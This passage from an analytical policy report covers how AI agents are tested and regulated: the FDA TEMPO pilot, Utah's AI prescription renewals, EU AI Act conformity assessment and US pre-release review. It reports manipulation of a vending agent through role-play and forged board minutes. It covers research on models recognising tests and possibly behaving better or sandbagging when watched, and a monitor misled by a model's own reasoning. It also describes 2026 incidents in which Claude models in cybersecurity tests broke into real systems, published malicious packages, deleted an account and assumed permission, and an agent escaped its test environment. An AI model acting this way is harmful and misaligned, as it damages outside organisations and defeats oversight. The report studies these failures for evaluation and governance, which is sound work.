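The FDA announced one such arrangement, the TEMPO pilot, in December 2025 to work with ACCESS, a Medicare payment programme for chronic conditions. According to Mondaq's *FDA Drives Digital Health Forward With Pilot Program For Chronic Condition Devices*, a selected maker can ask the agency not to enforce the requirement for authorisation before sale, along with certain rules on research, consent and ethics review. In return, the maker must share data on how its device performs.

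According to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*, the FDA plans to choose up to ten American manufacturers for its TEMPO pilot in each of four areas: early heart, kidney and metabolic conditions; more advanced ones such as diabetes; chronic muscle and joint pain; and behavioural health. Devices must pose no serious risk, a clinician must supervise the treatment, and patients must give enhanced consent. The agency announced the first participant on July 22, 2026, according to its *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026). MedTech Dive reports that participants now include Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

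The Precertification pilot failed because no company in it could skip the normal review. TEMPO avoids this problem because the FDA chooses not to enforce the legal requirement against a few companies, although the requirement remains in place.

People often seek treatment for depression when they feel worst, so better scores after three months of calls with a therapy agent would be weak evidence that the agent works unless there were a comparison group. Even if none of 500 patients suffers a given serious harm, its true rate could still be 0.6%. The FDA also has to judge that a device poses no serious risk before the pilot has produced the data that might show whether it does. A therapy agent's safety depends heavily on how it responds to callers who mention suicide, which may happen in only a few calls.

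### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah let an AI system make a decision that normally requires a doctor or another licensed prescriber. Software from Doctronic asks patients about their health and renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The trial excludes controlled substances such as opioids. A state office for AI policy set it up under a law that allows Utah to relax its own rules for a company that accepts certain conditions, but the state can't waive federal device law.

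Utah reduces doctors' involvement in prescription renewals in stages. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the prescription goes out. In later stages they review renewals afterwards, and eventually they review only a sample. California's driverless permits are staged in a similar way, but Utah bases its stages on the number of decisions instead of widening the conditions in which the system works.

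Doctronic's earlier evidence came largely from urgent care, which involves new complaints, rather than from prescription renewals. In its own comparison with doctors on 500 urgent-care cases, its treatment plans agreed with the doctors' in 99.2% of cases. The hard part of a renewal is noticing that an old prescription has become wrong, for example because the patient is pregnant or has started another drug.

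The first stage tests the right task, but 250 renewals is a small sample. If doctors find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 1,200 mistakes in 100,000 renewals. The sample will also include few dangerous cases. If 2% of patients on a blood pressure medicine have developed kidney trouble since their last prescription, the first 250 will include about five of them. Even if the system handles all five correctly, its error rate for such patients could still be as high as 45%. Utah could reduce the uncertainty cheaply by adding several hundred simulated patients with known reasons to refuse a renewal.

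Simulated patients would also test the doctors. A doctor who has approved 200 sensible renewals in a row may stop reading them closely and approve the next ones whether or not the system was right. If she approved a simulated renewal that should have been refused, the state would know that her other approvals are weak evidence that the system was right. The count of 250 should restart whenever Doctronic changes the underlying model.

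## Agents that behave differently in tests and in use

Utah would learn little from testing Doctronic's software on simulated patients if the software handled them differently from real ones. Unlike a pill, an agent can sometimes distinguish a trial from ordinary use. Its results also depend on who uses it and on the software around the model.

### One shop, two workplaces

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent that ran the company's vending machine and dealt with customers over a workplace chat. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the agent's losses at the *Wall Street Journal* to the same system that had improved in Anthropic's offices. But according to the newspaper's own account, *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), its reporters tried two versions of the agent, and the loss of more than $1,000 came with the older one.

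| | Anthropic's offices | *Wall Street Journal* |
|---|---|---|
| Older version (Claude Sonnet 3.7, working alone) | Lost money, partly by selling metal cubes far below cost | Gave away its stock and ended more than $1,000 in the red |
| Newer version (later models, with a second AI as "CEO") | Had few loss-making weeks by the end | Held its prices for a while, then made everything free |

The fair comparison is therefore along each row. Both versions did badly at the newspaper, but there is no separate loss figure for the newer version there.

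The improvement in Anthropic's offices had several causes. The agent got a better model, software for tracking customers and stock, and instructions to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The AI manager probably contributed little. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Some of the better test results came from easier customers, because Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals.

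One reporter exchanged more than 140 messages with the older version until it adopted the role of a Soviet vending machine and announced two hours of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule to stop it charging at all. Against the newer version, a reporter produced forged board minutes that suspended the AI manager's authority. The agent first identified the minutes as a probable fraud, but the manager eventually accepted them.

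The newer version could place orders of up to $80 by itself at the newspaper, but in Anthropic's offices it had to check with a human before buying anything. The basic job stayed the same, and Anthropic had not trained either version specially for it or added new defences against manipulation.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison took place inside the newsroom. The older version refused to order a PlayStation "under any conditions" when a handful of people were in the chat, then ordered one after nearly 70 journalists joined. The model was the same, but the agent's record of past conversations had also grown, and Anthropic suspects that this made it lose track of its goals. Nobody can separate the effect of the longer record from the effect of the extra users.

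Anthropic's tests had already shown this weakness. Staff had nearly talked the newer version into an illegal contract for onions and had convinced it that a colleague had been elected CEO. A reviewer who read those conversations would have expected trouble at the newspaper, but one who saw only the profit figures would have been reassured.

The newspaper was also an unusually hostile setting, since Anthropic had invited the reporters to attack the agent. Few customers would forge board minutes to get a free snack, but in a shop with a thousand customers a day, one who does is enough to exploit the agent. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the experiment has since grown into AI-run stores and cafés.

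### A score belongs to a configuration

An agent consists of a model and a *scaffold*, or harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, carries out its commands, shortens its memory when it gets too long and decides when to stop. The scaffold alone can change a test result. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. A rule restricting models that solve at least half of these tasks would therefore cover Opus 4.5 only if it were tested with Claude Code.

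The ranking of models can also change with the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 for a set of tasks on reproducing scientific results but only 0.15 for a set on using websites. The website estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from almost 0 to 0.58.

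Some apparent scaffold effects are noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold lowered GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks from 0.667 to 0.400, or by four tasks. But repeating another of the paper's tests, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with nothing changed moved the score by two tasks. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) found that the choice of model explained more of the variation in performance across eight scientific environments than the scaffold did. Even so, the scaffold can decide whether a product passes if its score is near the pass mark.

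A bigger budget doesn't reliably raise the score. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared ordinary and increased reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, agent and test. The extra effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models with three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one, because failing agents usually kept going instead of giving up. Testers therefore have to measure how a budget affects the score.

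An agent's measured success rate also depends on how many attempts it gets and how they are counted. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time, independently on each attempt, will solve it at least once in five attempts 83% of the time, but will succeed on all five only 0.2% of the time. A developer could report either figure. The first is more useful when failed attempts can be discarded, as when an engineer picks from several drafts of a program, and the second when they can't, as when an agent makes payments for a customer.

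A test result describes the configuration that was tested, which includes the model version, instructions, tools, permissions, memory, budget and number of attempts. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends trying several scaffolds (the software around the model) to learn about the model itself, and treating the scaffold as part of the product to assess what people will use. A regulator approving an agent is assessing what people will use, so its approval should name the configuration and extend to others only if somebody has tested them or shown that they behave like the approved one.

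### Can the model tell?

Even when a model has the same configuration in testing and real use, it may be able to detect that it is being tested. This ability is called evaluation awareness, and researchers measure it in several ways.

The most direct way to find out whether models can tell tests from real use is to ask them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The models' AUC, the measure used for the sepsis model, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 (guessing would give 0.5). The newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors. Needham and colleagues (2025), using a different set of records, had found AUCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' tasks. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model in that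 study still did worse than a simple human baseline.

These scores depend partly on the method. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in their models' judgements of real conversations came from which model had written the AI's side. Every model they asked judged conversations written by Claude models to be more like real use. Questions that worked best for one model could be nearly useless for another.

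Researchers can count how often a model mentions during a test that it might be in one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests at Britain's AI Security Institute. When the models reasoned before acting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 36.3% of cases and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. But the Opus preview was slightly better than Sonnet at recognising the tests when asked, so it may have suspected a test at least as often and mentioned it less.

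Measurements of models' internal activity support that reading. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the numbers inside a network as it processes a prompt. The probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six open models studied, with an AUC above 0.7 in each. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognized a test. The models were barely more likely to comment on being tested when the probe rated a prompt as most test-like.

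### Does noticing change behaviour?

Recognising a test is a problem only if it changes how the model behaves, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the AI Security Institute that found that newer open models mention being tested more often and that this makes them look safer than they are.

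Other studies found little effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which inserting or deleting remarks about being tested in open models' reasoning changed their answers only slightly, if at all. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), an earlier remark about a safety test raised a model's refusal rate by 3.9 percentage points, while a remark about an ability test raised it by 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise found only a weak link between detecting a test and acting on it, but examined that link in depth in only one model.

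Part of the disagreement may come from the methods. Deleting a sentence from a model's written reasoning leaves its internal signals in place, so a small effect doesn't show that recognition is harmless. Altering the internal signals can also damage a model in other ways. Heidari and colleagues found that strong alterations made one model return empty answers. Such damage could have caused some of the extra misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

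### Why more tests of the same kind do not help

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 4% of tasks it takes to be real and in 0.1% of tasks it takes to be tests. It recognises 90% of tests, and in real use it never suspects one. The measured rate is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.49%

The true rate in use is eight times higher than in tests. With 1,000 trials, testers would see about five violations and would be unsure of the exact rate. With a million, they would have a precise estimate, but it would still be 0.49%. Running more trials reduces sampling error but doesn't correct this error, because each new trial is also a test.

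Reweighting can't remove this difference either, because testers have no measurements from real use. In the earlier example of a changed mix, they could measure each setting separately and then recalculate.

Varying how recognisable the tests are can help. If the tests were realistic enough that the agent recognised only half of them, the measured rate would rise to 2.05%. Extending a straight line through the two results would then give an estimate of 4% for tests that the agent never recognised. This method requires that the two sets of tests differ only in realism. It also requires a reliable measure of how often the agent recognises tests, which does not yet exist.

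Awareness of being tested can also hide dangerous abilities. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, warns that if a model deliberately underperforms on a test of hacking skill, for example, its developer may release it without the safeguards it needs. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

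### Better disguises and a look inside

Souly and colleagues tried to make their tests harder to recognise. They rebuilt Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's commands, to imitate Claude Code. They then ran summaries of tasks that the institute's staff had given Claude Code through the simulation and asked models to pick out the simulated version from a pair. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

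The most important tests gave a model, working as a research assistant at an AI company, opportunities to sabotage safety research. Despite attempts to disguise these tests as real use, all the models Souly and colleagues checked rated them as more test-like than real coding work. The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but noted that a model might attempt it only when confident of not being caught.

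A model may recognise a test from the task itself, because few models have yet been asked to do such work for real. Souly and colleagues reply that the test still represents a real assignment if that assignment would arouse the same suspicion. This defence weakens as the work becomes routine, because a model that does such tasks every day has less reason to suspect that the next one is a test.

Another response is to let evaluators examine the model's internals. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluation awareness increasingly affects purely behavioral tests, particularly tests for deception. An evaluator with access to the internals could check whether signals linked to testing were active during a reassuring result, or suppress them and repeat the test. But a probe with an AUC of 0.7 ranks a random pair of one positive and one negative example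 in the wrong order three times in ten. For now, the method is better for casting doubt on a good result than for certifying one. Developers of the leading commercial models also usually don't give outsiders such access.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several models confused tests with real use in the other direction. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents, each involving a different Claude model, in the company's pre-release cybersecurity tests. The models had to break into a fictional target and find a piece of secret information. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. As is standard for such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

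- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used what it obtained to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted an account.
- An internal research model broke into an outside system, then stopped when it concluded that the system was real.
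- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and repeatedly tried to give up. A fault in the test software prevented this, and it went on to break into another organisation's machine.

At first, Anthropic mainly blamed the test setup. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) covered the first three incidents. The company then thought the models had attacked real systems because they mistook them for simulations. By September, it considered that explanation too generous. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When researchers replayed parts of the record with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

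Mistaking reality for a test is only part of the explanation. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and assumed it had permission. In replays, it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. Evidence that the company was real hardly changed this rate, but a notice forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and an explicit message from the operator reduced it to zero. A test of whether an agent can tell real from simulated would not have detected this problem.

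Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These percentages don't predict behaviour in use, because the AI running the simulation was actively trying to provoke misconduct and Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in practice. In every harmful run, the model had also written, correctly, that some part of the situation was fake, so the simulation can't show what these models would do if they were sure their surroundings were real.

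Awareness of a test can bias results in either direction. A model may behave better because it is being observed, or worse because it infers that its actions have no real consequences.

The company's pre-release checks had given no warning of misconduct this severe. The company had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Test length also mattered, because Opus 4.7 worked on its intended target for about 1,800 actions before it found the real company. A test that stopped at 1,000 actions would have recorded nothing wrong.

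### Approval to test

Test environments can fail, and in these cases they failed in more than one way. A model that has been told it has no internet access may still have it, so a tester should try to connect from inside the environment before each run. If the attempt succeeds, a separate device should block the connection. The environment should also include a working command that lets the agent stop.

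Monitoring adds another safeguard, but a monitor can repeat the model's mistake. When Anthropic applied one of its monitors to the Mythos 5 record, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. A monitor should therefore judge an agent's actions separately from the agent's explanation of them.

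Testers cannot always isolate an agent, because some abilities can be tested only on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. Testers who need a live connection could restrict it to named addresses, or have a person approve each action that would alter an outside system.

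All this happened during testing, so a review at the point of sale would have come too late to protect the organisations affected. Like the pedestrian in San Francisco, they had not agreed to take part in any test. Drug regulation deals with this by requiring permission before the first volunteer takes the drug. A similar check for agents with dangerous abilities would cover what the agent can reach, who can stop it and how quickly somebody would notice a problem.

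The last of these questions would have been worth asking about the Opus 4.6 incident. It happened in January, but Anthropic missed it in its first search, which covered roughly 141,000 records. The company found it in August, months after the finished model went on sale.

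## Conformity assessment of agents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act mostly regulates what companies put on the market, but Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, before the models went on sale. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and follows the pattern of older EU product-safety law, which, according to Nannini and colleagues, comprises more than 70 regulations and directives on products from toys to pressure vessels. Under these laws, the maker, which the Act calls the "provider", assesses its own product against legal requirements, declares that it complies and stays responsible for it.

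### How the Act treats a high-risk system

The Act doesn't mention agents, but they count as AI systems, and their providers' duties depend mainly on what the agents are for. A system is high-risk if it is a product that already needs an outside assessment, such as a medical device, or if it helps to keep such a product safe. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose falls within one of the eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education, employment and law enforcement. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk. If the same technology only summarises meeting notes, the provider has to do little more than tell people they are dealing with AI.

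The provider of a high-risk system has to

1. define the intended purpose and assess the risks, including those from misuse it can reasonably foresee;
2. meet requirements on data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
3. carry out a conformity assessment;
4. register the system in an EU database; and
5. monitor it after sale and report serious incidents.

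For most agents, nobody outside the company checks the third step. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers in seven of the eight areas assess their own systems. In the eighth, biometrics, a provider can do so only if it has fully applied the official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs a "notified body", an independent organisation authorised to assess products. Medical devices and similar products follow the assessment procedures in their own laws. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new act of parliament. The Commission's page doesn't yet include amendments made in 2026.

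Those amendments also moved the deadlines for the high-risk duties. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Gardhouse and colleagues give the new dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. According to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the earlier date applies to the eight areas, a delay of 16 months, and the later one to regulated products, a delay of 12 months. AI in machinery will now come under sector-specific rules, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The EU already takes this approach with aircraft.

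### When a changed system counts as new

Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance. The law treats a substantially modified system as a new one, which needs a new conformity assessment.

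Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after sale do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation. This rule resembles the FDA's change control plans, except that in most areas the provider would approve its own plan.

A provider therefore has a reason to plan for as many changes as possible. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies, notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. However, the provider must also have assessed the planned changes, and the changes must stay within the limits set in that assessment. It is not enough to state that the agent "may adapt to its users", since that could describe almost any change.

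Whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system has to assess the modified system. A customer legally becomes the provider by making such a modification or by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

### Three changes to a recruitment agent

Suppose a vendor sells a retailer an agent that ranks job applicants. Some questions about how the Act applies to this agent have uncertain answers, because in June 2026 the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, was still preparing guidelines on modification.

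| Change | Is a new assessment due? | Who must make it? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor retrains the agent every three months | No, if the vendor planned for it and the results stay within the assessed limits | The vendor, if one is due |
| The agent builds up a memory that alters its rankings | Yes, once the effect goes beyond what the vendor assessed and affects compliance | Probably the vendor |
| The retailer connects a tool that analyses applicants' videos | Probably, unless the vendor's assessment covered the tool | The retailer |

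If a vendor retrains its agent on a schedule, its assessment might specify the schedule, the type of data and a limit on bias. For example, the limit might be that the agent wrongly rejects qualified women at most 3 percentage points more often than qualified men. A new version with a gap of 2 points needs no new assessment. If the gap is 5 points, the vendor can discard the version or put it through a new assessment, which it might well fail. Without such a plan, retraining would require a new assessment only if it affected compliance, which the vendor would judge for itself.

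Small changes can add up if the vendor compares each version only with the one before, as happens with medical devices and their predicates. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it worries about the extra work for companies.

*Accumulated memory.* Suppose the agent keeps notes on which applicants managers choose to interview. After some months, the notes show that one manager rarely picks people with career gaps, and the agent starts ranking such applicants lower. Its behavior has changed without a released update or any change to the model's parameters.

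Nannini and colleagues consider adaptation within a single session part of an agent's normal behaviour if the provider foresaw and tested it. They think unplanned parameter updates may count as substantial modification. Memory that lasts between sessions and gradually changes what the agent does is among their hardest cases. The legal test is the same as for retraining, but it is difficult to say when the change became substantial. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product law, was written for separate software updates, after each of which somebody makes the product available again. A growing memory involves neither an update nor a new release. It is also unclear under the Act who made the change, since the vendor designed the memory but the retailer's managers supplied its contents.

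The vendor could measure the effect by running the same 1,000 applications through the agent with an empty memory and then with each customer's memory. For 200 customers, each round would produce about 200,000 rankings. Software can do this easily, but the vendor would need access to notes that contain personal data.

CERRE discusses a retailer that adds video analysis to its recruitment system, feeds the system staff records and starts using it for promotions too. It considers these changes together likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them. The video tool alone would probably count as one if it affected who got an interview in ways the vendor had never assessed. The retailer would then have to carry out the new assessment, and the vendor would have to help by providing documents and technical access.

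A retailer may be badly placed to do this. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, point out that developers know how their models fail while users know what they will use the models for, so nobody in the supply chain sees the whole system. CERRE also finds no direct duty on the retailer to tell the vendor about the change. The vendor could keep sending updates it had never tested with the video tool.

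The answer is less clear if the retailer starts with a general office assistant. If it sets up the assistant to rank applicants, it has created a high-risk system and must carry out a first assessment. But its staff might only ask the assistant to summarise a few CVs and compare the candidates, and CERRE finds it uncertain whether that makes the system high-risk. An agent with wide access might also start screening applicants as part of a larger task, without anyone deciding that it should. The vendor can try to avoid responsibility by excluding high-risk uses. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a bare disclaimer would not be enough under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 if the vendor's other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

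### Two criticisms of the Act

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift can't currently be placed on the EU market because they can't meet the Act's requirements. A provider has to show that its high-risk system still behaves as it did when assessed, which requires usable logs, effective human oversight and monitoring after sale. If the agent's behaviour shifts in a way the provider can't detect or describe, the provider can't tell whether the assessment still holds.

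Random variation makes drift harder to detect. Suppose the recruitment agent shortlists 60 of 200 applicants one month and 72 of 200 the next. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five, and the applicants may also have been better in the second month. To tell whether the agent had changed, the vendor would need its saved memory, tools and settings from both months, so that it could run both versions repeatedly on the same applications.

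The word "currently" is out of date. The April 2026 paper presented this as the existing legal position, but the high-risk duties for recruitment agents now begin in December 2027. The conclusion also covers only drift that the provider cannot trace. A provider in that position would plainly fail a duty to keep track of its agent's behaviour. It is not known how many agents drift untraceably, and Nannini and colleagues think that nobody has yet published adequate methods for measuring drift when several agents work together.

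Gardhouse and colleagues object more broadly that the Act governs artifacts, meaning individual models and systems, whereas an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions. For example, an agent that pays a company's invoices is normally not high-risk, because paying suppliers is not one of the eight areas, and raising its payment limit from €500 to €500,000 would not change that. This is partly deliberate, since the high-risk rules are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not company funds, but an agent can still become far more dangerous even if its tasks stay the same.

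A hospital example from CERRE supports the objection too. One vendor's system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another's monitors them afterwards, with more sensitive alarms for patients rated high-risk. The first vendor releases a planned update that improves accuracy for elderly patients, so no new assessment is due. But the ratings now mean something slightly different than they did when the second vendor tested its alarms, so the unchanged alarms may work less well.

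The Act classifies an agent by its intended purpose, so the same agent is high-risk in recruitment but not in note-taking. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore go too far in describing the Act as centred on artifacts. The weakness of this classification is that it relies mostly on the use the provider describes before sale, and little on the agent's permissions.

### What the Act already covers

The Act's definition of an AI system mentions "adaptiveness after deployment", so defenders of the Act can reply that lawmakers expected systems to change. Both papers accept this. The definition settles whether the Act applies to an adaptive agent, but not whether the agent can pass the assessment or whether the assessment would stay valid.

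The Act requires providers to manage risks throughout a high-risk system's life and to monitor it after sale, so it doesn't rely on a single check. This answers much of the complaint by Gardhouse and colleagues that the Act relies largely on reporting before sale. Their complaint applies better to what regulators see. Providers can generally meet their duties with periodic reports, so regulators can go a long time without seeing how an agent behaves. Regulators also have limited staff. The AI Office had about 125 people in late 2025, only some of whom enforced the rules on agents, while METR, a private organisation that mainly evaluates the risks of agents, had 30. The monitoring duties also wouldn't apply to the invoice agent, because it isn't high-risk.

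The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models. Providers of the most capable ones must evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents. Under a voluntary code of practice, they should also test models with tools and scaffolding, and hold back any model whose risks are unacceptable. This partly answers the objection about tools. But a model's developer can't foresee every tool a customer will connect, and these duties concern risks on a very large scale, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. They would almost certainly not cover a retailer's agent that wrongly rejected 300 applicants.

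### Listing actions and limiting permissions

Nannini and colleagues think a provider should first make a full inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They would pair this with permissions that the software around the agent enforces. For the recruitment agent, part of the result might look like this.

| Action | Limit enforced outside the model |
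|---|---|
| Reads applications | Read-only access, for open vacancies only |
| Schedules interviews | Can add calendar entries but not delete them |
| Sends rejections | A recruiter must release each one |

Software that gives a model no way to delete files protects them whatever the model outputs. An instruction not to delete files is not a security control, because an attacker may get the model to ignore it or the model may fail to follow it. Nannini and colleagues also recommend granting access only for the duration of each action, and keeping logs that show whether a person or the agent started each action.

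An inventory of an agent's tools would make the change rules easier to apply, because any unlisted tool would be a visible departure from what the provider assessed. It works badly for open-ended tools, though. "Runs program code" is one entry but covers a nearly unlimited number of actions, so the provider would have to restrict what the code can reach. An agent can also do harm within its permissions, as it can within a spending limit.

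In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority said that an agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and the power to take actions that affect people. Nannini and colleagues endorse this rule. A recruitment agent that sent rejections without human review would break it, since any applicant can hide instructions in a CV. The authority also wants providers to keep an agent's memory separate for each user and purpose and to delete it after a set time, which would limit drift as well as protect privacy.

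Nannini and colleagues propose tracing the remaining drift by saving the agent's tools, memory and rules at regular intervals and comparing its behaviour with the original assessment. They propose reassessing the agent when the difference passes a threshold. The vendor has to choose that threshold, and under self-assessment nobody else has to agree to it before the agent is sold.

Gardhouse and colleagues suggest less specific remedies. They want regulators to have a continuing view of how agents behave and the AI Office to pool information that no single company has. They also suggest using contract, liability and financial law to govern the settings in which agents work. These laws could cover the makers of outside tools, who often have no direct duties under the Act. CERRE worries more about too many assessments than too few, and asks for published examples of changes that do and do not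 count as substantial modifications. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which its paper appeared, and all three would benefit from a narrow definition of the term.

### Does the Act cover harm during testing?

If the Act did not apply to the 2026 tests in which AI models hacked outside organisations, none of these remedies would have helped those organisations. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters use, but not "testing in real-world conditions". The Commission is now examining incidents at OpenAI, where an agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and at Anthropic, whose models entered outside systems.

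Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported, on October 14, that the EU AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays more of that report, the Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Its questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far.

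The argument for the exemption is that these were tests and that the companies meant to keep the models isolated. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system conforms. A hacking exercise that reaches the internet by accident fits that definition poorly. The Act also allows supervised real-world tests of high-risk systems, with a registered plan and participants' informed consent, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models.

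The argument against it is that the models broke into real systems, whatever the companies intended. The Commission may also be able to avoid the question. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then be enforcing the model provider's duty to assess risks, and would use the test as evidence of a breach. The code of practice gives this some support, since according to Gardhouse and colleagues its risk assessments inform decisions about whether a company may develop a model, as well as whether it may release one. But the code is voluntary and can't widen the Act's scope.

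A broad reading of the exemption would leave outsiders without the Act's protection at a stage when developers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. A very narrow reading could impose the full duties on routine trials, such as showing some users a new version or giving selected customers early access. One compromise would be to exempt a test only if the developer had taken adequate steps to isolate it. Developers would then have to justify how they set up their test environments.

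The Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings. In early December, its spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and Stanciuc reports that investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January. The Commission has also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. If it finds that a company broke the Act, it can fine that company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

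## Government review of frontier models before release

The European Commission can fine a developer for assessing a model's risks badly, but the developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release the model. For about a decade, Americans have proposed requiring such approval, usually citing the FDA as an example. In 2026 the US government began to exercise something close to this power without a specific law authorizing it, and members of Congress wrote bills that would create the power explicitly.

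### From algorithms to frontier models

In 2016 the lawyer Andrew Tutt wrote an early proposal, *An FDA for Algorithms*, for a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had shown that they were safe and effective. By 2023 the debate had moved to general-purpose models. At the hearing where Gary Marcus called for an FDA-like regime, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for a licensing agency. Carpenter and Ezell list several proposals from that period, including one from Microsoft. Some would have required a licence to develop a model, some to release one, and some to operate a large data centre.

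In December 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published *Safe before Sale* by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop. They proposed approval gates during development and before release, with developers responsible for proving safety. Companies that build products on someone else's model might need approval too, since their choices also affect the risk.

Congress discussed government review of frontier models before release but did not enact it. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar companies from deploying models that don't meet its requirements, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

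### A voluntary review in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was unusually good at hacking. In May a White House adviser likened the checks such models should pass to those on "an FDA drug". The executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 was much milder. It lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. It also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

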